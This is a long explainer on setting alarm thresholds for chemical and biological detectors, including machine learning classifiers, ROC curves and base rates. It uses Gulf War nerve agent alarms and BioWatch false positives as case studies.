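# Setting alarm thresholds for machine learning detectors of chemical and biological attack

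## How a detector turns an air sample into an alarm

A chemical or biological detector draws in air, measures some property of what the air carries, and sounds an alarm when the measurement looks enough like an attack. The main concerns are toxic vapour, especially nerve agent, for chemical detectors and aerosols, which are clouds of fine particles or droplets carrying bacteria, viruses or toxins, for biological ones. Armies place these detectors upwind of their troops, and more than 30 jurisdictions in the United States operate air samplers for BioWatch, a federal network that began in 2003.

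A detector can only measure an attack indirectly, through an electric current, a flash of light or a quantity of copied DNA. Soot, pollen or a harmless soil bacterium can sometimes produce much the same reading as an attack. A harmless substance that does this is called an interferent. The detector usually converts each reading into a score, a number that is higher the more the reading resembles an attack. Someone then has to choose the threshold, or operating point, which is the score at which the alarm sounds.

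### Vapour detectors: counting and timing ions

The M8A1 was the main nerve agent alarm of US forces in the 1991 Gulf War. According to GulfLINK's *How the M43A1 Detector Unit works*, a US Defense Department account, a pump draws air past a radioactive source that breaks the molecules into ions (electrically charged pieces). A baffle filters out the lighter, less stable ions of ordinary air, and a collector picks up the current from the heavier ions that nerve agent forms. When the change in current matches the critical concentration of agent, the electronics set off the alarm, in less than two minutes. The change in current is the score, and the change that matches the critical concentration is the threshold. The horn sounds the same whatever substance raised the current. The US government accepted a greater chance of false alarms, according to GulfLINK, so that troops could count on a warning.

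Ion mobility spectrometry, now the preferred technique for field detection of chemical agents, adds a measurement of how fast the ions travel. An electric field pulls them along a gas-filled tube, and bulky ions generally take longer to reach the far end than compact ones. Software converts the drift time t into a "reduced mobility":

K₀ = (L² / (V × t)) × (273.15 / T) × (P / 760)

Here L is the length of the tube, V the voltage across it, and T and P the temperature (in kelvin) and pressure (in millimetres of mercury) of the gas. The last two factors correct for operating conditions, so a given ion should in principle have the same K₀ on every instrument. The alarm sounds if a peak in the signal falls inside a preset window around the known K₀ of any threat substance.

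In practice K₀ is less steady. Hauck, Harden and McHugh (2018), in *Current Status and Need for Standards in Ion Mobility Spectrometry*, put the accuracy of published values at ±2% at best, and calculate that the resulting windows span between 4 and 16% of the expected drift time. Moisture adds further error because water molecules cluster around an ion and slow it down, and the formula contains no term for water. Humidity can therefore move a harmless peak into the window or a real agent's peak out of it.

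A window works as a threshold. The score is how close a peak is to its expected position, so widening the window lowers the threshold.

### Aerosol triggers: making particles glow

Biological agents travel as particles, not vapour, so detecting them relies on a different principle. Proteins and certain coenzymes in cells fluoresce, meaning they absorb ultraviolet light and give off light of a longer wavelength. *Systematic characterization and fluorescence threshold strategies for the wideband integrated bioaerosol sensor* (Savage, Krentz and colleagues, 2017) describes a commercial research instrument that examines particles one at a time. A red laser detects each particle and gives an estimate of its size. If the particle is large enough, two xenon lamps flash ultraviolet light at it, about ten millionths of a second apart, and light detectors record the glow in three channels. A common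 hand-set rule classes the particle as fluorescent when its glow in a channel exceeds the instrument's background by three standard deviations. The operator measures that background by firing the lamps into an empty chamber.

Ordinary air is full of fluorescent particles, so the alarm depends on a sudden rise in the signal rather than on any single particle. The National Academies' *Summary of Conclusions and a Path Forward*, from a 2005 study of detectors fast enough to warn people during an attack, describes sensors that use the rate of change to tell a rapid release from the slower drift of the natural background. Outdoors, at modest sensitivity, these sensors at the time gave between one and tens of false alarms a day, depending on the threshold and the biological particles already in the air. Some false alarms come from non-biological materials. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), a report by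 the US Congress's audit office, lists soil and diesel exhaust, along with pollen, as common materials that fluoresce in the same range as a threat agent.

Fluorescence can be measured quickly but gives little information about what a particle is. Kwaśny, Bombalska and colleagues (2023), in *Fluorescence Methods for the Detection of Bioaerosols*, distinguish warning, classification and identification, and reserve identification for biochemical methods such as DNA sequencing. They conclude that fluorescence alone allows only a rough real-time separation of warfare agents from interferents. Engineers therefore often use a fluorescence sensor as a trigger, a fast, nonspecific device whose alarm starts air sampling or a more specific test.

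### Laboratory PCR: copying DNA from a filter

BioWatch is among the slower, more specific detection systems. Its roughly 600 collectors draw air through filters, which staff carry to a laboratory. According to GAO, sampling takes up to 24 hours, collection and transport up to 4, and laboratory work up to 8, so a result arrives 12 to 36 hours after a filter first captures an agent. That is too late to warn people to put on masks, but health officials can use the result to start treating people before they fall ill.

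The laboratory extracts DNA from the filter and runs a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which in theory doubles the amount of a chosen DNA sequence in every cycle of heating and cooling. The National Academies' *BioWatch PCR Assays* (2015) explains that a fluorescent reporter molecule tracks this growth, and the instrument records the cycle at which the signal rises above background. This number is called the threshold cycle, or Ct, but it is a measurement, not an alarm threshold. Unlike a score, Ct is higher when the sample contains less DNA. A sample with a thousandth of the DNA needs about ten more cycles, since ten doublings multiply the amount by 1,024. The laboratory uses a cutoff Ct to decide whether a sample is positive, and accepting later cycles as positive is equivalent to lowering the alarm threshold on a score.

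If the first test finds the one DNA sequence it looks for, the laboratory runs a second panel that looks for at least three more. The laboratory director normally declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result" only after this second step. The result shows that the target DNA was detected but doesn't establish that an attack occurred, because a harmless organism genetically close to a threat agent (a "near neighbour") may carry the same sequences.

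### Where machine learning enters

The mobility window, the three standard deviations and the cutoff Ct are rules that people wrote, and each uses a small part of what the instrument recorded. A mobility spectrum contains many peaks with heights and shapes, and a fluorescent particle has a size, a rough measure of shape and three brightness values. A machine learning classifier uses the whole record. During training, its developers give it many readings labelled "agent" or "background", and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's weights until its output, a learned score, tends to be higher for agent readings than for background readings.

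Recent work applies this to both families of fast sensor. *Conditional Generative Framework with Peak-Aware Attention for Robust Chemical Detection under Interferences* (2026) tests a learned chemical detector on mixtures with varying amounts of interfering substance. It uses gas chromatography and mass spectrometry, which separate a mixture and then sort its fragments by mass, and replaces the nerve and blister agents with legally obtainable compounds of similar structure. *Extracting Patterns of Chemical Information from Differential Mobility Spectrometry Measurements* (2026) deals with a close relative of ion mobility spectrometry and with the long-standing problem that humidity and temperature alter the mobility of ions. For biological detection, Biotech Spain's *A new method enables near real time identification of airborne bacteria* describes a prototype by Fontal and colleagues that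 combines laser-induced fluorescence with machine learning. Its developers say that it still needs validation under real conditions, with particle mixtures closer to ordinary air. Tests on surrogates and simple mixtures show that a classifier can learn to distinguish the samples it was given, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform on a street or a battlefield.

A detector that uses a learned score still needs a threshold. If the classifier returns 0.7 for one reading and 0.2 for another, someone must decide how high a score has to be to set off the alarm. Some software shows only a label such as "agent" or "clear", but it still applies a threshold internally, perhaps a default that the buyer never chose.

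### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

A detector makes a decision each time it compares a score with its threshold, and each decision has one of four possible outcomes. The table names the outcomes and gives the number of times each occurs in an invented example of 100,000 decisions, 100 of them made during an attack.

| | Attack under way | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm sounds** | Detection: 90 | False alarm: 999 |
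| **Alarm stays silent** | Miss: 10 | Correct silence: 98,901 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that set off the alarm, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of attack-free decisions that set off the alarm, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. The detection rate and the false positive rate have different denominators. A laboratory can estimate the detection rate by releasing agent or a substitute in a test chamber, and the false positive rate by running the detector in air known to be free of agent.

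The base rate is the probability, before anyone takes a reading, that an attack is under way. In the example it is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. It depends on how often attacks occur rather than on the detector, so chamber tests cannot measure it.

The predictive value is the share of alarms that real attacks cause. In the example, 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, so the predictive value is about 8%. A soldier who hears this alarm has roughly a one in twelve chance of being under attack, even though the detector stays silent in 99% of attack-free decisions. The predictive value is low because the base rate of attacks is low. There are so many attack-free decisions that the 1% that trigger false alarms outnumber all the attacks. If the same detector were used where attacks are ten times rarer, the predictive value would fall to just under 1%.

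Finally, the cost ratio is the cost of a missed attack divided by the cost of one false alarm. If it is 1,000, the 10 misses in the table cost as much as 10,000 false alarms, about ten times the number that occurred.

### What moving the threshold can and cannot do

A detector's scores vary in clean air because dust, humidity and traffic vary. They also vary during attacks, because a cloud may be dense or thin when it reaches the inlet. If the two ranges of scores overlap, no threshold can separate every attack from clean air. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. The National Academies describe this as an inherent trade-off in PCR tests, and it applies equally to ion currents and scores from machine learning models.

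Suppose a lower threshold raises the detection rate in the example from 90% to 95% and the false positive rate from 1% to 3%. Misses fall from 10 to 5, and false alarms rise from 999 to 2,997. The lower threshold therefore adds about 400 false alarms for each additional attack detected, which is worthwhile at a cost ratio of 1,000 but not at 100.

Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Raising the threshold moves the detector along this curve, and the amount of detection lost for a given drop in false positives varies from one part of the curve to another. Savage and colleagues tested 69 kinds of aerosol and found that raising the fluorescence threshold from three to nine standard deviations above background removed much of the interference from mineral dust and other non-biological particles,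 while the share of biological material above the threshold hardly fell. The higher threshold helps atmospheric scientists identify biological particles, but it does not help distinguish a threat agent from harmless bacteria or pollen, which also stay above it.

To reduce misses and false alarms together, a detector needs a different curve, which requires a better measurement or a better use of it. In ion mobility detectors, for example, narrowing the detection window excludes interferents, but on its own it also excludes some true peaks. Hauck and colleagues propose calibrating each instrument against a reference chemical whose mobility is known to ±0.2% or better. The window can then be narrow and still be in the right place, so false alarms fall without an increase in misses. Schaefer, Allers and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Detection of Chemical Warfare Agents*, change the sensor itself.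 Their spectrometer works at low pressure with much stronger fields, and it records how an ion's mobility changes with the field. An interferent that matches a nerve agent on ordinary mobility is less likely to match it on this second property as well.

A better classifier can have the same effect on the curve without new hardware if the old rule did not use all the useful information in the sensor data, but it cannot recover information that the sensor never recorded. If two organisms produce the same fluorescence in every channel, training cannot teach a classifier to tell them apart from fluorescence alone.

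### The station example

The rates above are per decision, and a detector that runs all day makes many decisions. The National Academies envisioned in 2005 that fast biological detectors would take a measurement every one to two minutes. A station with one detector that makes one decision every two minutes makes 720 decisions a day and 262,800 a year. If an attack on this site happens once in 1,000 years, and each attack coincides with one decision, the base rate is one in 262.8 million decisions. All the figures for this station are invented for illustration, and no record of past attacks could confirm the assumed attack frequency.

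The false alarm frequency is the number of false alarms per day or year at one site. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the number of decisions made in that time. At a false positive rate of one in 10,000, which would look excellent in a laboratory report, the station, which takes a reading every two minutes, would sound about 26 false alarms a year, or one every two weeks on average. The alarms would probably come in clusters, because successive readings share the same air and one dust cloud can set off a run of them.

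## What counts as a false alarm: Gulf War nerve agent alarms and BioWatch

The invented station sounds about 26 false alarms a year. An alarm is false if no attack was under way, and the false positive rate counts all such alarms, whatever their cause. But anyone who has to repair the detector, or decide what to do the next time it sounds, also needs to know the cause, and false alarms have at least four possible causes.

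A malfunction is a fault in the detector, such as a low battery or sand inside it, that sets off the horn regardless of what is in the air. An interferent alarm occurs when a working detector reacts to a harmless substance such as exhaust. A near-neighbour alarm occurs when a DNA test reacts to a harmless relative of the threat organism. In a natural occurrence, the threat organism really is in the air, but it came from soil or animals rather than from a release.

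A near neighbour is a kind of interferent, but it is harder to identify as the cause of a false alarm. A soldier who suspects that exhaust set off a detector can move it away from the truck or try another instrument. But a laboratory that repeats its DNA test on a near neighbour will get the same result every time, because the sequence the test detects is on the filter.

| Cause | Is the detector working? | What is in the air | What reduces such alarms |
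|---|---|---|---|
| **Malfunction** | No | Possibly nothing unusual | Maintenance; a separate fault signal |
| **Interferent** | Yes | Another substance with a similar reading | A higher threshold; better placement; a more selective sensor |
| **Near neighbour** | Yes | A harmless relative with the same DNA sequence | A test for a different sequence |
| **Natural occurrence** | Yes | The threat organism, with no attacker | Knowledge of the local background; other evidence of a release |

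A higher threshold appears in only one row. It is usually the wrong remedy for the other causes, and a programme that raises its threshold after every false alarm can lose detections without preventing many false alarms.

### The M8A1 in the desert

US forces took more than 12,000 M8A1 alarms to the Gulf, according to the Department of Defense. The department put the number at about 13,200 in written answers printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *United States Dual-Use Exports to Iraq* (1994). A company-sized unit might have four to six alarms.

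The Department of Defense lists the alarm's detection limit as 0.1 to 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre of air for the G-series nerve agents, which include sarin, and 0.4 for VX. The department told the senators that the only known effect of nerve agent at the lower level was pinpoint pupils. This sensitivity came with poor selectivity, meaning that the alarm also responded to things other than nerve agent. The department's list of triggers includes engine exhaust, burning rubber, insecticides, heavy tobacco smoke, and the smoke of rocket propellant, signal flares and smokescreens. Strong vibration from heavy vehicles or incoming artillery could also set it off.

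Field reports from 1990 and 1991 describe alarms caused by malfunctions as well as by interferents. Batteries that normally lasted 72 hours ran for 30 to 32 in the desert, and a low battery sounded the alarm. The chemical staff of the 24th Infantry Division complained that units were putting on protective gear because of flat batteries, and asked for a different signal for low power. In September 1990, four months before the fighting began, an Army message reported that sand and exhaust were setting off many detectors, which operators then could not reset, so units were sending them away for repair. The 1st Cavalry Division traced one alarm to a detector placed too close to vehicle exhausts. The remedies for these three problems are a separate low-battery signal, a better cleaning procedure and placing detectors farther from exhausts, none of which involves changing the alarm threshold.

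Some false alarms are hard to classify. A Marine battalion reported that residue from the smoke of burning oil set off its alarms. The smoke is an interferent, but the residue also dirties the detector, which may then keep sounding in clean air. Other alarms were not false in any of the four senses. Operators tested the horn during daily maintenance, and although the procedure required them to warn everyone nearby, a soldier farther away could not tell a test from an alert.

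According to the Department of Defense, the alarms sounded so often that some soldiers lost confidence in them or turned them off. Donald Riegle, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, said veterans had told the committee's staff the same. Turning a detector off eliminates its false alarms but also prevents it from detecting an attack. People in laboratory experiments have reacted to unreliable alarms in the same way as the soldiers.

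### How often a detector sounded

Nobody appears to have counted alarms per detector, so any estimate has to rely on two poor sources. The lower estimate comes from the Defense Department, which told the Senate Banking Committee in 1994 that the Coalition had experienced "many, probably thousands" of false chemical alarms. If that means fewer than 10,000, and every one came from an M8A1 detector, the average M8A1 gave less than one false alarm in the 43 days between the start of the bombing and the ceasefire.

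The high estimate comes from a veteran's testimony, published by the Department of Defense, that chemical alarms went off three to four times a day. If he was hearing the four to six detectors of one company, each detector sounded once every one to two days. At that rate, all 13,200 detectors would have produced roughly 280,000 to 570,000 alarms over the 43 days, at least dozens of times the official figure.

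The official figure is probably too low, and the veteran's is probably too high. Officers are unlikely to have reported every alarm that they traced to a truck within minutes, and the official figure is hard to reconcile with the Department of Defense's own statement that alarms were frequent enough to make soldiers switch them off. The veteran may have heard maintenance tests and the alarms of neighbouring units, and he may have served in an unusually smoky place. The department's *11th Marines* (1998), an investigation of why one artillery regiment had logged so many chemical alerts, found that some had begun elsewhere and reached the regiment by radio, so one alarm can appear in several units' logs.

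The average M8A1 probably sounded more than once in six weeks but less than once a day. If we treat the detector as making one decision every two minutes, which is about its response time, those limits correspond to false positive rates of one in 31,000 and one in 720. There were so many detectors that even the lower rate would have meant about 300 false alarms a day across the theatre.

Many veterans noticed that the alarms began to sound much more often once the Coalition started bombing Iraq in January 1991, and some inferred that the bombs had released nerve agent. The Defense Department told the senators that units had switched on more detectors at that point, in case Iraq retaliated. More detectors produce more false alarms at the same false positive rate. To distinguish between the two explanations, an investigator would need the number of alarms per operating detector before and after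 the bombing began, which cannot be calculated from the surviving totals.

### The case that some of the alarms were real

If Iraqi nerve agent did reach Coalition troops, some of these alarms were detections. The Defense Department told the Senate Banking Committee that follow-up procedures had never verified an alarm, but an unverified alarm is not necessarily false. The usual follow-up was the M256 kit, a set of manual chemical tests that takes 15 minutes to check for nerve agent, while the M8A1 alarm responds in under two. A thin puff of agent could set off the alarm and blow away before anyone finished the test.

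Tucker (1997), in *Evidence Iraq Used Chemical Weapons During the 1991 Persian Gulf War*, collected the strongest evidence that some of the alarms were real. He had served on the staff of the presidential committee on Gulf War illnesses, and he drew on declassified logs. A brigade log of the 101st Airborne Division for 28 January records two detections of nerve agent within 45 minutes, the first confirmed with one M256 kit and the second with two. Three years before Tucker's paper, the Defense Department had told the Senate that the records reviewed until then contained no positive kit readings, so its general denial rested on an incomplete search. Tucker also lists detections by Czech chemical defence units between 19 and 24 January. The Defense Intelligence Agency judged these probably valid, though it could not confirm them.

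Tucker accepts that Iraq did not use chemical weapons on a large scale, since no Coalition soldier suffered severe chemical injuries, but argues that it used them sporadically. *Meteorological and intelligence evidence of long-distance transit of chemical weapons fallout* (2012) instead attributes the agent to Iraqi chemical weapons sites that Coalition aircraft bombed on the night of 18 January. The next day, alarms sounded hundreds of kilometres to the south. Officials had considered only smoke that spread along the ground, and reasoned that a cloud dense enough to reach the troops would have killed people near the sites. In the paper's account, the plumes rose through the still night air near the ground into a layer of fast wind, which carried them south over the heads of anyone nearby. Satellite images and weather charts support this route, so agent could have reached the troops, but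 they don't establish how much did.

The Defense Department also relied on models when it argued against fallout. It told the senators that contamination from the southernmost storage site would not have spread beyond 11.1 kilometres, when the nearest troops were 150 kilometres away. GAO's *Gulf War Illnesses* (2004) later concluded that the department's plume modelling could not adequately support its conclusions about which troops were exposed. This finding removes one argument against exposure, but it is not evidence that troops were exposed.

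On the evening of 19 January, the Czech units measured between 0.003 and 0.05 milligrams of nerve agent per cubic metre. The M8A1 needed at least 0.1 to sound. If the Czech readings were right and typical, the air held too little agent to set off an M8A1, and the American alarms that day had some other cause. Denser pockets could have drifted past particular detectors, but fallout could explain the alarms only if there were a great many such pockets. Troops could still have breathed low levels of sarin without any M8A1 sounding. Army safety sheets treated long-term exposure to 0.0001 milligrams per cubic metre, a thousandth of what the alarm needed, as hazardous.

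Other substances could also cause false positives in the instruments used to confirm an alarm. Palfreman, a television producer who surveyed the Gulf War detectors for the US broadcaster PBS, lists pesticides, smoke and strong bleach as causes of false positives in the M256 kit, which is why the manuals told soldiers to repeat the test. The most capable detector was the Fox, a vehicle carrying a mass spectrometer. Its quick first analysis could mistake petroleum products for sarin. The crew was supposed to stop and run a full spectrum before believing the result, but many crews were driving with tank columns and had no time to stop.

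At Kuwait International Airport, a Fox crew recorded traces of three different chemical agents within 100 metres of one another and printed the results. According to *Suspected Chemical Incidents 'Unlikely,' Reports Conclude*, from the US military's news service, DVIDS, a disposal team found nothing the next day and the post-war clean-up found no chemical weapons there. Investigators attributed the readings to battlefield contaminants. Detecting three agents in such a small area is itself a reason to suspect a false alarm, since a smoky mixture can resemble several agents at once more easily than an enemy can deliver them.

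Pentagon investigators were less decisive about some M8A1 alarms. In the Department of Defense's *11th Marines NBC Activity*, they judged the presence of agent "unlikely" in one incident because there had been no casualties, no incoming fire and no positive kit tests. In another incident, a radio operator recalled in 1995 that M8 alarms had sounded at two or three in the morning on the night of 20 January 1991, followed by two or three positive tests for nerve agent.

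Medical researchers have since used the alarms as a measure of exposure. *The effect of disease misclassification*, an analysis of 6,497 deployed veterans, found that the odds of Gulf War illness, a chronic condition with many symptoms, were about four times as high among those who had heard nerve agent alarms (adjusted odds ratio 4.12, 95% interval 3.40 to 5.00). The association was about half as strong under two other definitions of the illness. It is not easy to dismiss, because alarms that were random noise should not predict illness at all, and a mixture of many false alarms and a few real ones should produce only a weak association.

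Gulf War nerve agent alarms sounded most where there was exhaust, oil smoke and insecticide, and where troops feared an attack and took pyridostigmine bromide, a drug meant to protect them against nerve agent. Any of these could explain a link between alarms and illness even if no sarin was present. *PON1 Status in Relation to Gulf War Illness* compared 295 sick veterans with 103 healthy ones and found that illness was associated with alarms only in people with one variant of an enzyme that breaks down certain nerve-acting chemicals. Within that group, the association appeared only among those who had also taken the drug. That pattern could reflect nerve agent acting on vulnerable people, or the drug acting together with something else. The subgroups are small, and sick veterans may also remember alarms better than healthy ones.

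The evidence is consistent with a few real detections of trace amounts of agent, and the Czech readings are the best candidates. It does not support the idea that real agent caused a substantial share of the M8A1 alarms. If there were 2,000 alarms and ten were real, the predictive value was 0.5%.

### The M22

The Army's replacement for the M8A1 was the M22, an ion mobility spectrometer. In 1997 the Department of Defense expected it to detect mustard as well as nerve agents and to give fewer false alarms, especially from petrol and diesel exhaust. The expectation is reasonable because the M22 also measures how fast the ions travel, but it was a forecast made before fielding, which was due to begin in March 1998.

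A stronger claim is that the M22 gave no false positives during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. False detections of some kind were common. *Chemical smoking guns flame out why (2003)*, written that April, describes a familiar sequence in which troops announced a find and further analysis overturned it a few hours later. Those first readings may have come from other instruments, so they don't refute the claim about the M22. Supporting the claim would require a log of every alarm, the number of hours the detectors ran, and a definition of false positive. The definition matters because a unit that classes alarms from flat batteries and dirty inlets as "faults" can report no false positives after a week of alarms. Without such a log the claim is unproven, and it is also unlikely because so many interferents affect ion mobility.

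### BioWatch: 149 results and no attack

BioWatch alarms are far better documented than the Gulf War alarms, because each one went through a laboratory. The laboratories declared 149 BioWatch Actionable Results from 2003 to 2014, according to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015). Investigators linked none of them to an attack or a threat to public health.

All 149 came from the tests for just two threats: *Brucella*, bacteria that cause brucellosis, and *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularaemia. Most came from the *Francisella* tests, and scientists attributed these to a harmless relative of *F. tularensis* that lives in the environment. Experts told GAO that before BioWatch nobody had a reason to look for such relatives or to ask how common they were. The test designers had chosen DNA sequences that distinguished the pathogen from the organisms they knew about, which did not include some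 of those in the air over American cities.

Near neighbours are difficult for any detector developed before deployment because the developer can test for cross-reaction only against a collection of known organisms, which is smallest at the start. Running the BioWatch network was, in effect, the first large survey of the background, and it revealed near neighbours when they triggered alarms.

False alarms were rare per filter. If about 600 collectors each produced one filter a day in 2010, that year's 23 results came from some 219,000 filters, or one in 9,500. That rate is close to the one in 10,000 assumed for the invented station, and the number of false alarms was also similar, at one every 16 days across the country. The totals are similar because the station's single detector makes 720 decisions a day, while BioWatch made one decision a day at each of hundreds of sites.

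### Was a near neighbour a false positive?

Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention called the results false positives. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs BioWatch, objected to the term. Alexander Garza, then its chief medical officer, responded to press criticism in 2012 by saying that the programme had run more than seven million tests without a false positive. In its 2015 reply to GAO, the department again claimed "proven operational success" in detecting airborne organisms of public concern.

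The department's central point is sound. A DNA test is meant to detect certain sequences on the filter. Those sequences were there, and a second round of tests confirmed it. The chemical reactions worked and the technicians made no mistakes. An actionable result does not by itself mean that an attack has occurred, so calling it false wrongly blames the laboratory for reporting an attack.

The argument is strongest when the threat agent occurs naturally. If the wind had lifted true *F. tularensis* from the ground, the test would have identified the organism correctly, and the local health department might have wanted to know. GAO does write that threat agents that occur naturally in many parts of the United States have triggered results, but it attributes the majority of results to relatives that do not cause disease. In those cases, the test matched a sequence but identified an organism that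 was not present. GAO defines specificity as the probability of a negative result when the threat agent is absent, so a near neighbour that tests positive is a false positive by that definition. The department's own officials also told GAO that they changed the tests in 2011 and 2012 to reduce false positives.

The two sides are answering different questions. Whether the DNA was there is a question about the test's chemistry, and whether the pathogen was there is a question about its design. A city has to act on whether there was an attack. The threshold for an attack alarm should be judged by that last question, because a harmless result causes the same disruption whatever produced it. An engineer who wants fewer false alarms also needs the other two answers, since they show what to change.

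### Denver, August 2008

BioWatch reported *F. tularensis* at the Democratic National Convention in Denver on the day Barack Obama was due to accept the presidential nomination before about 80,000 people. David Willman of the Los Angeles Times reported in 2012 that Colorado officials considered an evacuation, antibiotics for those exposed and a change to the speech. After about six hours they concluded that the alarm was false, and the speech went ahead.

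Under BioWatch procedures, a committee of local health officials and emergency services decides with federal officials whether a laboratory result indicates a risk. They first assess the local situation and then hold a national conference call. Besides the laboratory result, they can consider whether other collectors nearby were also positive, whether anyone is ill, whether the police know of a threat, and how earlier results turned out.

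Earlier results gave strong but limited reassurance. Laboratories had declared 71 BioWatch results by the end of 2007, and none came from an attack. If each result had the same independent chance of coming from an attack, the 95% upper confidence limit on that chance would be about 4%. The true chance is probably much lower, because biological attacks are rare. But an attack is more likely during a political convention than on an ordinary weekday in the same city. The officials in Denver needed a base rate for that day and place, which no one could look up.

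### The cutoff, the assays and the fall to zero

BioWatch could reduce its false alarms by moving its threshold or changing its tests, and it did both between 2008 and 2012. The threshold is the highest Ct that counts as positive, where Ct is the PCR copying cycle at which the signal appears. If the threshold is lowered by three cycles, a sample needs about eight times as much DNA to count as positive. GAO explains that raising the threshold gives more false positives because PCR sometimes copies DNA from outside the target.

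The operating point depends on both the cutoff and the number of DNA sequences that must react, so a programme can make the alarm stricter by lowering the cutoff or requiring more sequences. *Current Quality Assurance (QA) Approach* (Isbell, 2018) describes the procedure used in 2017. A Ct below 40 on the screening test counted as "reactive" and sent the sample to verification. For most agents, three different DNA sequences then had to react before the sample was positive.

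How much a stricter cutoff helps depends on the cause of the false alarm. Unrelated DNA that matches the test poorly tends to be copied inefficiently and show up late, so a lower Ct cutoff removes it. But the DNA of a near neighbour with exactly the target sequence is copied as well as the pathogen's. Its Ct then depends on how much of it the filter caught, so a lower cutoff discards weak samples of both. Only a test for a different sequence can tell the two apart.

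The yearly counts, with the changes beside them, are as follows.

| Year | Actionable results | Change to the testing |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 8 | |
| 2004 | 19 | |
| 2005 | 4 | |
| 2006 | 9 | |
| 2007 | 31 | |
| 2008 | 16 | March: *Brucella* tests end |
| 2009 | 20 | |
| 2010 | 23 | |
| 2011 | 14 | August: stricter Ct cutoff; November: new screening tests begin to arrive |
| 2012 | 5 | December: new screening tests complete; tests to tell *Francisella* species apart |
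| 2013 | 0 | |
| 2014 | 0 | |

BioWatch stopped testing for *Brucella* in March 2008 because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had moved it to a lower threat category, not to reduce false alarms. The change removed one source of false positives, but it also meant that BioWatch could no longer detect *Brucella*. The number of false positives still rose again in 2009 and 2010, all of them from *Francisella*.

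The stricter cutoff of August 2011 moved the programme along its existing ROC curve, giving up some sensitivity for fewer false positives. Changing the tests themselves can give the programme a better curve. The new screening tests, from the Defense Department, targeted different sequences from the verification tests. Until then BioWatch had used one family of tests for both steps, so an organism that caused a false positive in screening was likely to cause another in verification. In December 2012 the laboratories added tests designed to distinguish disease-causing *Francisella* from its harmless relatives. They run these tests when the screening test for *Francisella* is positive.

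After that last change there were no actionable results in 2013 or 2014, which chance does not explain well. If results had continued at the 2012 rate of five a year and arrived independently, the probability of two years without any would have been about one in 22,000. The true probability is higher because results probably did not arrive independently, since one patch of harmless bacteria can set off several collectors or the same one repeatedly. But two years without actionable results, directly after the introduction of a test aimed at the known cause, are what one would expect if the test worked.

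GAO was more cautious. It called the decline consistent with better specificity, but pointed to large, unexplained swings in earlier years, such as the fall from 19 to 4 between 2004 and 2005, when nobody had made a comparable change. It did not do its own analysis of the cause. The changes of 2011 and 2012 also overlapped, so the annual totals don't separate the effect of the cutoff from that of the new tests. The difference matters because the cutoff reduces sensitivity, while choosing a better sequence need not. The laboratories could have separated the two effects by running the old and new procedures side by side on stored filters, including those that had produced earlier false alarms.

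A count of zero false alarms does not prove that a detector is good, because a laboratory that had stopped detecting anything would also report zero. The rate at which BioWatch would detect a real attack is not reliably known.

GAO's yearly count stops at 2014, so we can't tell from it whether the zeros continued. The 2017 procedure that Isbell describes still included the tests for telling *Francisella* species apart. Since 2011, the programme had also sent its laboratories more than 45,000 quality control samples to check their work, some containing target DNA and some blank, and it had set a benchmark of 2% for false positives. The samples with target DNA also contained an artificial tag sequence. If a real filter tests positive and also carries the tag, the laboratory knows that control material has contaminated the filter, which is the BioWatch equivalent of a malfunction.

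These checks are much less able to detect a new near neighbour. The blanks are pieces of used filters from each laboratory's own area, so they contain material from real city air, but staff choose them from filters that have already tested free of agent. A filter carrying a relative that triggers a false positive would have been excluded. The blanks can therefore reveal contamination and careless work, but they leave out the organisms that caused most of the 149 results. According to GAO, the National Academies concluded that no permanent solution exists, because bacteria keep evolving and new relatives keep appearing. The Academies advised BioWatch to keep testing its assays against an updated collection of near neighbours.

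## Choosing a threshold when attacks are rare

Better tests and placement remove some false alarms, but some attacks will still produce the same scores as harmless air. Someone therefore has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional attack detected.

People who set thresholds by feel choose very different ones. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked about 250 technicians to find the cracks using ultrasound or eddy currents. Swets, Dawes and Monahan report in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000) that the technicians' false positive rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Swets had already argued in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* (1992) that decision analysis can find the threshold that suits a given situation. The method needs the detector's ROC curve, the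 base rate of attacks and the cost ratio.

### From two score distributions to a curve

Suppose the detector at the invented station runs for years in clean air and its owner records every score. These scores form the background distribution, in which most fall near the average and a few lie far above it. Scores recorded during attacks would form a second distribution with a higher average. Assume that both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with the same spread, and that scores are measured in standard deviations from the background average. If the attack scores average 4.27, the detector catches 90% of attacks when its threshold is set to give one false alarm a day.

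The false positive rate is the share of the background distribution above the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of the attack distribution above it. Each threshold therefore gives one point on the ROC curve.

| Threshold | False positive rate | False alarms a year | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 8 | 61% |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 355 | 90% |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 5,980 | 99% |

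Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 raises the detection rate by 29 percentage points and adds about 350 false alarms a year. Lowering it again from 3 to 2 adds only 9 points and more than 5,600 false alarms a year. The slope of the curve measures this tradeoff as the increase in the detection rate divided by the increase in the false positive rate when the threshold is lowered very slightly. The slope falls from about 2,900 at a threshold of 4 to 40 at 3 and 0.6 at 2.

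Engineers developed the curve to analyse radar. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025), researchers in the Second World War plotted both rates against the threshold, and radar researchers plotted the rates against each other only after the war. Swets and his colleague Tanner then introduced the method to psychology.

### The cheapest point on the curve

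Write π for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate. The average cost of one decision is then:

Expected cost = π × (1 − D) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − π) × F × (cost of a false alarm)

The loss from a miss here means the extra loss compared with a detected attack, since people also suffer losses in attacks that a detector catches. Finding figures for the losses from misses and false alarms is a separate problem.

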